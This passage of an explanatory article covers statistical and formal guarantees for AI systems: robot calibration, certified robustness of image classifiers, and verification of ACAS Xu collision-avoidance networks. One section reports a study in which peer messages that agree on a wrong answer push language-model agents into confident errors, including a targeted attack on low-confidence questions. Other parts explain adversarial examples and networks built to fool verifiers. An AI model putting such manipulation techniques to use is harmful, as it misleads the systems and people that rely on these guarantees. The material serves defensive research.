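In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate on whether the whole task succeeds. They run complete tasks with each of many candidate thresholds and count the failures, which include fumbled grips as well as bad plans. A threshold passes if a robot whose true failure rate was at the permitted limit would be very unlikely to fail so few times. The more candidates they test, the stronger the evidence each one needs, as when testing 1,000 versions of a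 model on the same questions. The program uses the passing threshold with the fewest requests for help.

In simulation, the robots met the target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task type, and in the twelfth they reached 78.9%, short of the 80% target. Depending on the model, they asked for help at 21% to 49% of decision points on average. Some targets were low. On long tasks, one model had a target of 40%, achieved 42.7%, and asked for help at two thirds of its decision points. The "expert" that answered was another trained policy, which can also be wrong.

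### When calibration changes behaviour

Liu and colleagues let the robot store the expert's corrections and look them up later. This changes the robot's behaviour, so they need a new set of calibration tasks after every update, just as a robotaxi fleet's count of safe miles, strictly speaking, restarts at zero when its software changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes the same point about robot controllers, where a threshold is valid only for the policy the robot was using when the engineers collected the data.

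Calibrating a robot can change how people behave around it, which can make the calibration invalid. Suppose a delivery robot learns from recorded encounters how far pedestrians stray from its predictions, and starts to leave them more room. Pedestrians notice and begin to walk in front of it, which they never did in the recordings. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because the robot's policy is updated using data that the policy itself affects.

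Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeatedly recalibrate the robot's safety margins. In each round, the robot uses its current margins, records how others react, and computes new margins from those recordings. Binny and Dixit prove that the margins converge if the reactions are mild enough. Suppose a change of size 1 in the others' behaviour changes the margins by at most L, and a change of size 1 in the margins changes the others' behaviour by at most M. If L × M is below 1, each round changes the margins less than the one before, and they approach values that fit the behaviour they produce. Before they converge, each set of margins has a guarantee only for how others behaved in the previous round. Binny and Dixit tested the method in simulations with two or three agents, which doesn't establish that real pedestrians react mildly enough.

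### Peers that agree on a wrong answer

Language-model agents increasingly read one another's messages, and this can also break a conformal guarantee. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four small open models for 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each model answered alone during calibration, but before the test it read an invented conversation in which other models gave their answers.

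Coverage fell from 90% to 74% when these peers all gave the same wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they were all correct or disagreed.

Hu and Su then averaged the four models' probabilities into one system, as a company might. Its coverage under wrong peers fell from 90% to 76% overall. On the tenth of questions where its confidence in the right answer was just high enough to keep that answer, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker who didn't know any of the answers could also apply pressure only to the tenth of questions on which the system reported the least confidence. This cut coverage on those questions from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage only from 90% to 86%.

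The experiment also included KnowNo's rule of acting when one option is left and asking otherwise. Hu and Su looked at questions on which wrong peers had changed the system's preferred answer from right to wrong. In 12% of these cases, the wrong answer was the only one left, so the system acted on it without asking. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71%.

The standard repairs did little. Reweighting has no effect if the input is only the question, because the questions haven't changed and every weight is 1. If the input also includes the conversation, the engineer can't calculate the weights, because they are ratios of fixed probabilities and an attacker can write a new conversation at any time. Giving each model its own threshold still left three of the four models with coverage between 61% and 74%. The fourth, Gemma-2-9B, kept 90% coverage, so the weakness varies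 a lot between models.

Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but the defender must know in advance what kind of pressure to expect. The average set also grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original calibration without pressure. Hu and Su recommend not letting the system act alone, even when only one option is left, where outsiders might influence the messages that agents exchange.

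## Image classifiers that provably ignore small changes

An attacker can make an ordinary neural network mislabel most of the photographs it normally labels correctly by changing their pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. The attacker finds them by calculating which changes most reduce the network's confidence in the right label. Random test images almost never contain such changes, so a network can have an excellent test score and still be easy to fool.

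Engineers have proposed many defences, and stronger attacks have broken most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that testing a network can show only that a particular attack failed. A certificate proves that, for a given image, no change of size up to r alters the network's prediction.

The size of a change to an image is usually measured in one of two ways. A colour image stores three values per pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, which is ordinary distance. The L∞ ("L-infinity") size is the largest change to any single value. With an L2 budget of 1.0, an attacker can change one value by all 255 steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each. With an L∞ budget of 2/255, the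 attacker can change every value by up to two steps.

Even small changes to an image allow an enormous number of possible pictures. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. If each value can move by up to two steps either way, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ possible pictures. A certificate covers all of them, so it is a worst-case guarantee for the neighbourhood of one image.

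### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues showed how to certify a classifier of any size without examining its internal workings. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, asks the original "base" classifier to label them, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel value changes by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier.

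Suppose the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change with an L2 size below

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

alters the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a fraction p of the bell curve lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. If an attacker shifts the image, the cloud shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The proof uses the most fragile base classifier that gives the winning label to 99% of the original cloud. That classifier gives other labels to the remaining 1%, located where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. This region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For 99% of the original cloud to lie on the near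 side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. After a shift of 0.5, about 91% of the cloud is still on the near side. After a shift of 1.16, the centre of the cloud is on the boundary and the vote is tied. Any other base classifier with the same p gives the winning label to at least as much of the shifted cloud.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. Its radius is the largest that can be proved from σ and p alone, because the base classifier might be the most fragile one consistent with those values.

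The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, is usually run at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical L2 size of about 194, compared with 1.16 for the certified change. The base classifier therefore has to recognise very noisy pictures.

### Why the certificate can fail

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

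1. Label 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the lower bound is 99% and the radius is 1.16. At most one run in a thousand produces an invalid certificate, because the random noise happened to yield the label unusually often and p was overestimated.

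This uses the same kind of statistics as counting a robotaxi's miles, but the assumptions are much safer. The engineer's own random number generator produces the trials, so they are independent and come from the right distribution. The photograph can come from anywhere, so the certificate is just as valid for one unlike anything in the training data.

The sample size limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the engineer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the other labels have a combined probability of at most 6.9 in 100,000. The lower bound on p is then 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Even a base classifier that gave every picture the same label could not get a larger radius from this procedure. Using 10 million copies would raise the limit only to 4.8σ.

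In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and speeds up certification nearly tenfold. Predicting a label without certifying it takes less time. Cohen and colleagues did this in 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but their classifier abstained on 12% of images because no label was far enough ahead in the vote. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a change within the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied. The classifier may then often abstain, though it will rarely give a different label.

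### Results on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0, after training the base classifier on noisy images. More recent systems use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise from each noisy copy before an existing classifier labels it. The proof still applies because the two networks together form another base classifier.

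Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately and so produces images slightly different from those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that misled the classifier most, then trained the classifier on the results. Their certified accuracies of 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at 1.0 are among the highest of 2025 and 2026, but they tested only 100 photographs, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

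Adding more noise (a higher σ) allows larger certificates but makes pictures harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off with an existing diffusion model and classifier. At σ = 0.5, the system certified 52.4% of photographs at radius 1.0 and none at 2.0. At σ = 1.0, it certified 37.4% at radius 1.0 and 24.0% at 2.0. They then used another smoothed classifier to pick the noise level for each image. They proved that this is sound as long as the choice of noise level is certified not to change within the radius, and they checked their proofs by computer. After further training, the combined system certified 48.0% at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed noise level does better at either radius if it is chosen for that radius in advance.

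*LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), produces each certificate from a single run of the network, without sampling, and the certificates have no chance of failure. The network consists of operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotating a list of numbers, shifting values across the picture or taking absolute values. Changing the image by 0.3 therefore changes the network's output by at most 0.3. In a yes/no classifier where a positive score means "yes", a score of 0.4 stays positive under any image change smaller than 0.4. With two billion adjustable numbers, *LipNeXt* certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at radius 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this type.

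| Classifier | Certified at L2 radius 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Accuracy without attack (model used at 1.0) | Chance that a certificate is invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 57% | at most 0.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 79% | at most 0.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 74.0% | at most 0.1% |
| Hu and colleagues | – | 22.4% | 41.0% | none |

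### Training against the worst case

Certified training is the leading approach for L∞ changes. Ordinary training reduces a network's loss on each training image. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst altered image an attack finds, but the attack may miss a worse one. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the loss over all allowed changes to the image, usually calculated by tracking the range of values each number inside the network can take. After training, a program called a verifier tries to certify each test image by computing tighter bounds and splitting difficult cases into easier ones.

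*CTBENCH* (2024) shows, using handwritten digits, that training affects whether a network's robustness can be proved. An adversarially trained network read 99.47% of the digits correctly, and 98.97% when attacked with changes of up to 0.1 per value. It may be just as robust as a network trained on the bounds, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten digits within 1,000 seconds each. The network trained on the bounds read 98.87% correctly, and the verifier certified 98.26%.

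Photographs are much harder. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six networks produced by recent certified training. For each network, a leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and pictures 64 pixels across.

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
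| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | regular | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | regular | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | regular | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Images count as uncertified if the verifier ran out of time on them. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network could therefore be robust on up to 74.6% of images, and the regular one on up to 72.6%. The wide network may be more robust despite its lower score.

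*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared four training methods over a wide range of settings and found that progress at larger radii has stalled. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the oldest and simplest method was still among the best when standard accuracy was the priority. The paper also criticised the common practice of choosing a method's settings by its score on the test images. When the settings were chosen on separate images, test results were consistently worse. Each certificate is valid either way, but the practice exaggerates how many new images a network will both label correctly and certify.

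### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" qualifies for a certificate of unlimited radius on every picture, and it is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10. A more useful network may also have a certificate for a wrong answer, such as labeling a husky a wolf. Certified accuracy excludes these errors because researchers know the correct labels of their test images and count only the right answers. Someone with a new photograph gets a label and a radius, but no confirmation that the label is correct.

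Certified accuracy is also an average over a test set, so like any test score, it may not hold on different data. On images from a different camera it could be much lower, even though every individual certificate would still be valid.

Proving that a stable classifier is correct requires knowing the right label for the original image, and that label must be right for every image in the region. The first condition holds for labelled photographs, but a new photograph almost never lies within 2/255 of one. The second can fail if the region is large. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits until people read a different digit, while staying within regions where classifiers provably kept their answers. Because the classifiers kept their answers, they mislabelled the altered digits.

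Stability protects an agent against tampering. Suppose the agent receives a photograph that someone may have altered by an L2 distance of less than 0.5. If its classifier certifies the received photograph to a radius of 0.5, the original lies within the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same label, though that label may be wrong for other reasons. The agent can check the radius without knowing the correct label, and it can pass the photograph to a person if the radius is too small.

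### The cost in accuracy

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly, while the regular certified network reached 83.5% at a radius of 2/255 and 57.2% at 8/255. The images themselves may not make this loss of accuracy unavoidable. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least 0.21, or about 54/255, in at least one pixel value. A classifier could therefore label all of those images correctly and keep each label the same under changes of up to 8/255. But this doesn't mean that anyone knows how to train a classifier that does the same on new images.

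Smoothing retains more accuracy on large photographs, but it is weak against L∞ changes. Changing every value of an ImageNet photograph by a single step is invisible but has an L2 size of 1.52, so a certificate with radius 1.16 does not cover it. The same change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has far fewer values, has an L2 size of only 0.22.

Other kinds of noise don't solve this. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a broad class of noise that acts on each value independently, the largest L∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values. The result holds for a fixed amount of noise per value, but Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise, so σ can grow with the resolution and offset some of the loss.

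### Rotation, camera motion and text

Real attackers aren't limited to tiny pixel changes. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels drastically, and shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can greatly change the values along every edge. Neither is small in L2 or L∞ distance. Pixel distances are popular partly because they are easy to state exactly, but researchers can also define the region a guarantee covers by the movement that produces the change.

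An attacker who rotates a picture controls one number, the angle, instead of 150,528 pixel values. Linyi Li and colleagues (2021) certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs against every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way. They rotated each photograph to many closely spaced angles, certified each rotated version by ordinary smoothing with pixel noise, and calculated how much the picture could change between neighbouring angles. If the certified radii are larger than that change, the certificates cover every angle in between. They used this method because the proof for added noise doesn't carry over to a vote over randomly rotated copies. A computer fills in values between pixels when it rotates a picture, so two rotations of 10 degrees don't give exactly the same result as one of 20.

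Camera motion is harder to certify at a useful scale. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a classifier has to recognise indoor objects while the camera moves. Its creators used detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel could change. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which is usually less than a moving robot would vibrate. Another benchmark uses a learned image generator to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, so a proof covers only the slants that this generator can produce.

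Text has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change, since one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The competition's text benchmark includes questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. Each question has generated variants with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. The benchmark represents each variant as a list of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains the lists for a question's variants. Verifiers must prove that a small network classifies everything inside the box as the same kind of question. The box may exclude phrasings that nobody generated and include sentences with a different meaning.

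## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks, a set of small networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, became the standard test case for proving properties of trained networks because their correct behavior is easier to specify than an image classifier's. A handful of numbers describes an encounter between aircraft, and engineers can state what an aircraft should do over a whole range of those numbers. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a husky, so a certificate for an image classifier covers only images close to one picture.

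Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system. A planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, has a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which advises the aircraft to turn left or right. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than three megabytes.

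Each network receives five numbers about the aircraft and another one nearby, known as the intruder:

- ρ, the distance between them in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- v, the aircraft's own speed in feet per second
- u, the intruder's speed

The angles are in radians, so ψ is close to π (about 3.14) when the two aircraft fly in opposite directions. The network scores five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (carry on) and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. With five possible previous advisories and nine time settings, there are 45 networks, each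 with 300 neurons in six layers.

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that such testing wasn't enough for networks that accept a continuous range of inputs, since a fault could lie between any two tested points. They wrote down ten properties the networks should have and set out to prove them.

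### Two of the ten properties

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. The network must not advise "clear of conflict":

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and u ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Property 8 concerns a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. With so much time left, the network should either continue the weak turn or end it:

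if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ u ≤ 1200, then "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

Both are worst-case properties, so one bad input anywhere in the region makes them false.

### Why each neuron splits the problem

To prove a property, a verifier looks for a counterexample inside the region. If it can show that there is none, the property holds.

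Most of a network's arithmetic is easy to reason about. Each neuron adds up the previous layer's values with fixed weights, and a standard method called the simplex algorithm can decide whether a list of such linear equations and inequalities has a solution. But each neuron then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

The ReLU function passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If each neuron were fixed as either passing its value on or outputting zero, the whole network would be linear, and the simplex algorithm could determine whether the property holds. With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

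Katz and colleagues proved that no shortcut is likely to work for every network. They showed that the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, because the network only has to run once, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly when it exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

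is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A puzzle of this kind has n such conditions, some with "not a" in place of a, which the network computes as 1 − a. Adding the n results gives n exactly when every condition holds. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all these puzzles fast, and computer scientists have looked for such a method for half a century without success.

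The theorem covers the worst case, but Reluplex was built on the hope that real networks are easier to verify. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU. Simplex looks for values that satisfy the linear part, and the program then repairs the neurons whose two variables don't match. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same neuron five times. A few splits are often enough to fix all the other neurons. For each of the ten properties, the program nested at most 69 splits on average, far below the 300 that the simplest approach might need.

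### Bounds first, splits second

Most of today's leading verifiers start from the other end, with the same ranges of values that certified training uses. A tiny network shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Each of the two ReLUs outputs a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 on y. This bound is correct but too loose, because the two ReLUs can't both output 1 at the same time. Splitting the region at 0 proves that y never exceeds 1. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

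This method is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds for a region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it splits the region in two, or into one case where a chosen neuron is on and one where it is off, and tries again on each part. Meanwhile, it searches for counterexamples using ordinary adversarial attacks.

With tighter bounds, a verifier needs fewer splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the same result without a split. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the latest competition, propagates such linear bounds on graphics processors. Other verifiers use boxes, polyhedra, or zonotopes, which are many-sided relatives of the parallelogram. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) states that each shape must contain every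 value that can occur. The shape may also contain impossible values, which can make the verifier fail to prove something true but never lets it prove something false.

A verifier is sound if it never approves a false statement, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Branch and bound on a ReLU network can be both, because it eventually fixes every neuron as active or inactive, and the remaining problem is linear.

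### From ten days to a few seconds

In 2017, general-purpose solvers were close to useless for this. Katz and colleagues gave several of them four hours for each of eight simple questions about the networks. The best answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, none in more than 93 seconds. The ten real properties were much harder:

| Property | Result for the networks tested | Computing time |
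| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 unsettled | 110 hours |
| 2. Same intruder: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3 hours |
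| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | unsettled | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": no other turn | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | proved | 6 hours |

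That is about ten days in total. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had also suggested this difference, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They accepted the failures of property 2 because the networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. So a refutation can also mean that somebody wrote the wrong property.

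The same networks are now an easy benchmark. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues extended properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, which made 186 questions, and gave each tool just under two minutes per question. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Most answers took a few seconds, partly thanks to graphics processors. Judging by the order of the results, 39 of the counterexamples concern property 2, six concern properties 3 and 4, and the other two concern properties 7 and 8. The six are on three networks that Katz and colleagues had not tested, for aircraft with at least a minute left before they lose vertical separation, when flying straight on may be sensible. Reluplex never settled property 7, but α,β-CROWN refuted it in less than half a second.

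### How far verification reaches in 2026

The main part of the competition had 3,373 questions about networks for vision, aircraft, power grids, databases, malware detection and other uses. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 main benchmarks for 2025. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks.

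The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions, and none of its answers turned out to be wrong. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and call it "vibe-coded".

The 94% reflects the choice of questions more than neural networks in general, since people propose benchmarks that they think a verifier has some chance of solving. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, came with 18 questions, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18. The two transformers in a separate vision benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of their 200 questions. A transformer multiplies input-dependent values by one another, and these products are much harder to bound than a ReLU. Both transformers are deliberately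 shallow and narrow, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one.

The transformers behind language models have up to millions of times as many parameters as the ACAS Xu networks. The team behind NeuralSAT, another of the competing verifiers, has started developing a method for verifying them, called ZonoGPT. Even with a fast enough method, somebody would still have to specify the property to be proved and the set of texts it covers, and nobody has done that for most of what people ask of a chatbot.

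### Can the verifiers be trusted?

A proof about a network normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network and input. The verifier makes rounding errors too. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but Katz and colleagues said that this did not guarantee soundness.

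Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that the gap matters. They searched systematically and found images that a supposedly complete verifier had certified, but that an attacker could alter within the certified limits to change the label the network gave when it actually ran. They also built networks whose weights made another verifier give wrong results. Such errors are unlikely to occur by chance in a well-behaved network, but someone who wants a bad network to pass verification could plant them.

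Rounding also caused problems for the competition organisers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated region, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes borderline cases reproducible but no less arbitrary.

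Then there are ordinary bugs. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, and eight of the 13 tools lost points this way:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
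| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column includes both false proofs and badly reported counterexamples, which are less dangerous. Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples.

False proofs are also harder to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but the organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, a verifier that came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer questions, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. All 200 proofs may be right, but the competition results don't establish that. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly all questions with counterexamples that an attack could find, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

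Two benchmarks address this by using problems built to have known answers. One consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks by much the same method as in the NP-completeness proof. CORA got one of them wrong. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples hidden where standard attacks tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in its 60 questions and made one mistake, its only one in the competition, while NeuralSAT made eight mistakes. CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples but made no false claims, so its results on this benchmark were consistent with soundness.

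Katz and colleagues reported counterexamples to property 2 on 35 of 36 networks. If the 2026 list is in the usual order, the leading verifiers found counterexamples on 34 of the same networks and proved the property for the other two. Either rounding in Reluplex or a slightly different formulation of the property would explain the difference.

A better remedy is for the verifier to output its proof. For the small network above, the proof that y never exceeds 1 consists of the split at 0 and a line of algebra for each half. In the half where x is at least 0, y equals x and x is at most 1, which contradicts y > 1. A proof for a larger ReLU network can take the same form with many more splits, where each case ends in a combination of inequalities that contradict one another. A short program can check every step in exact arithmetic, regardless of how the verifier found the proof. Katz and colleagues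 named checkable proofs as a goal in 2017, research groups have since built verifiers that produce them, and the competition's organisers would like to require them eventually. A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it doesn't account for rounding in the aircraft's own computations. That requires bounds that allow for rounding, and PyRAT's developers say its bounds do so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

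### Proved networks that still collide

Even if all of this works and property 3 is true beyond any doubt, we would still learn very little from it about collisions. The property covers aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft about 20 feet to the side.

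The other properties have a similar limit. Each describes one output of one network at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves in response. Researchers call properties of a single output open-loop and properties of the whole encounter closed-loop. Katz and colleagues listed a proof of actual collision avoidance as future work.

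Five years later, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. All their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, constant speed for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. A system that fails under these conditions cannot be proved safe under realistic ones.

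Their method avoids analysing the inside of the networks. Before a network runs, the program rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid. Every point within a grid cell then leads to the same advisory, and running the network once reveals it, whatever its size or design. The program then works backwards from the collisions:

1. It takes all states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and divides them into small cells. Only relative positions matter, so it can always put the intruder at the centre of the map, flying east.
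2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, it calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. It runs the networks on the grid points in that earlier set and keeps only those where they would have given that advisory.
4. It repeats the last two steps, second by second, into the past.

If every trail ends before the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the distance at which the system starts to give advice, then no flight in the rounded system ends in a collision. If a trail gets past that distance, the rounded system has a flight that ends in a collision. The rounding alone may have caused that collision, so Bak and Tran then make the grid finer. They prove that repeated refinement eventually leads either to a proof that the rounded system is safe or to a flight that ends in a collision under the original networks.

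The original networks, which used no rounding, led to collisions. They steered the aircraft from a safe distance to within 500 feet of an intruder that never turned. Under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe. Adding rounding to a controller is thus one practical way to make its safety provable, though it makes the advice slightly coarser.

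This result doesn't contradict the earlier proofs. A flight can end in a collision without breaking any of the proved properties, because each property covers a small part of the input space and applies to a single moment, not a whole flight. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that whatever ACAS Xu uses today is unsafe. But a large research community competed for five years to prove ten properties of these networks faster, and the important property, that flights using the networks avoid collisions, was not among them.

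### Controllers that come with a certificate

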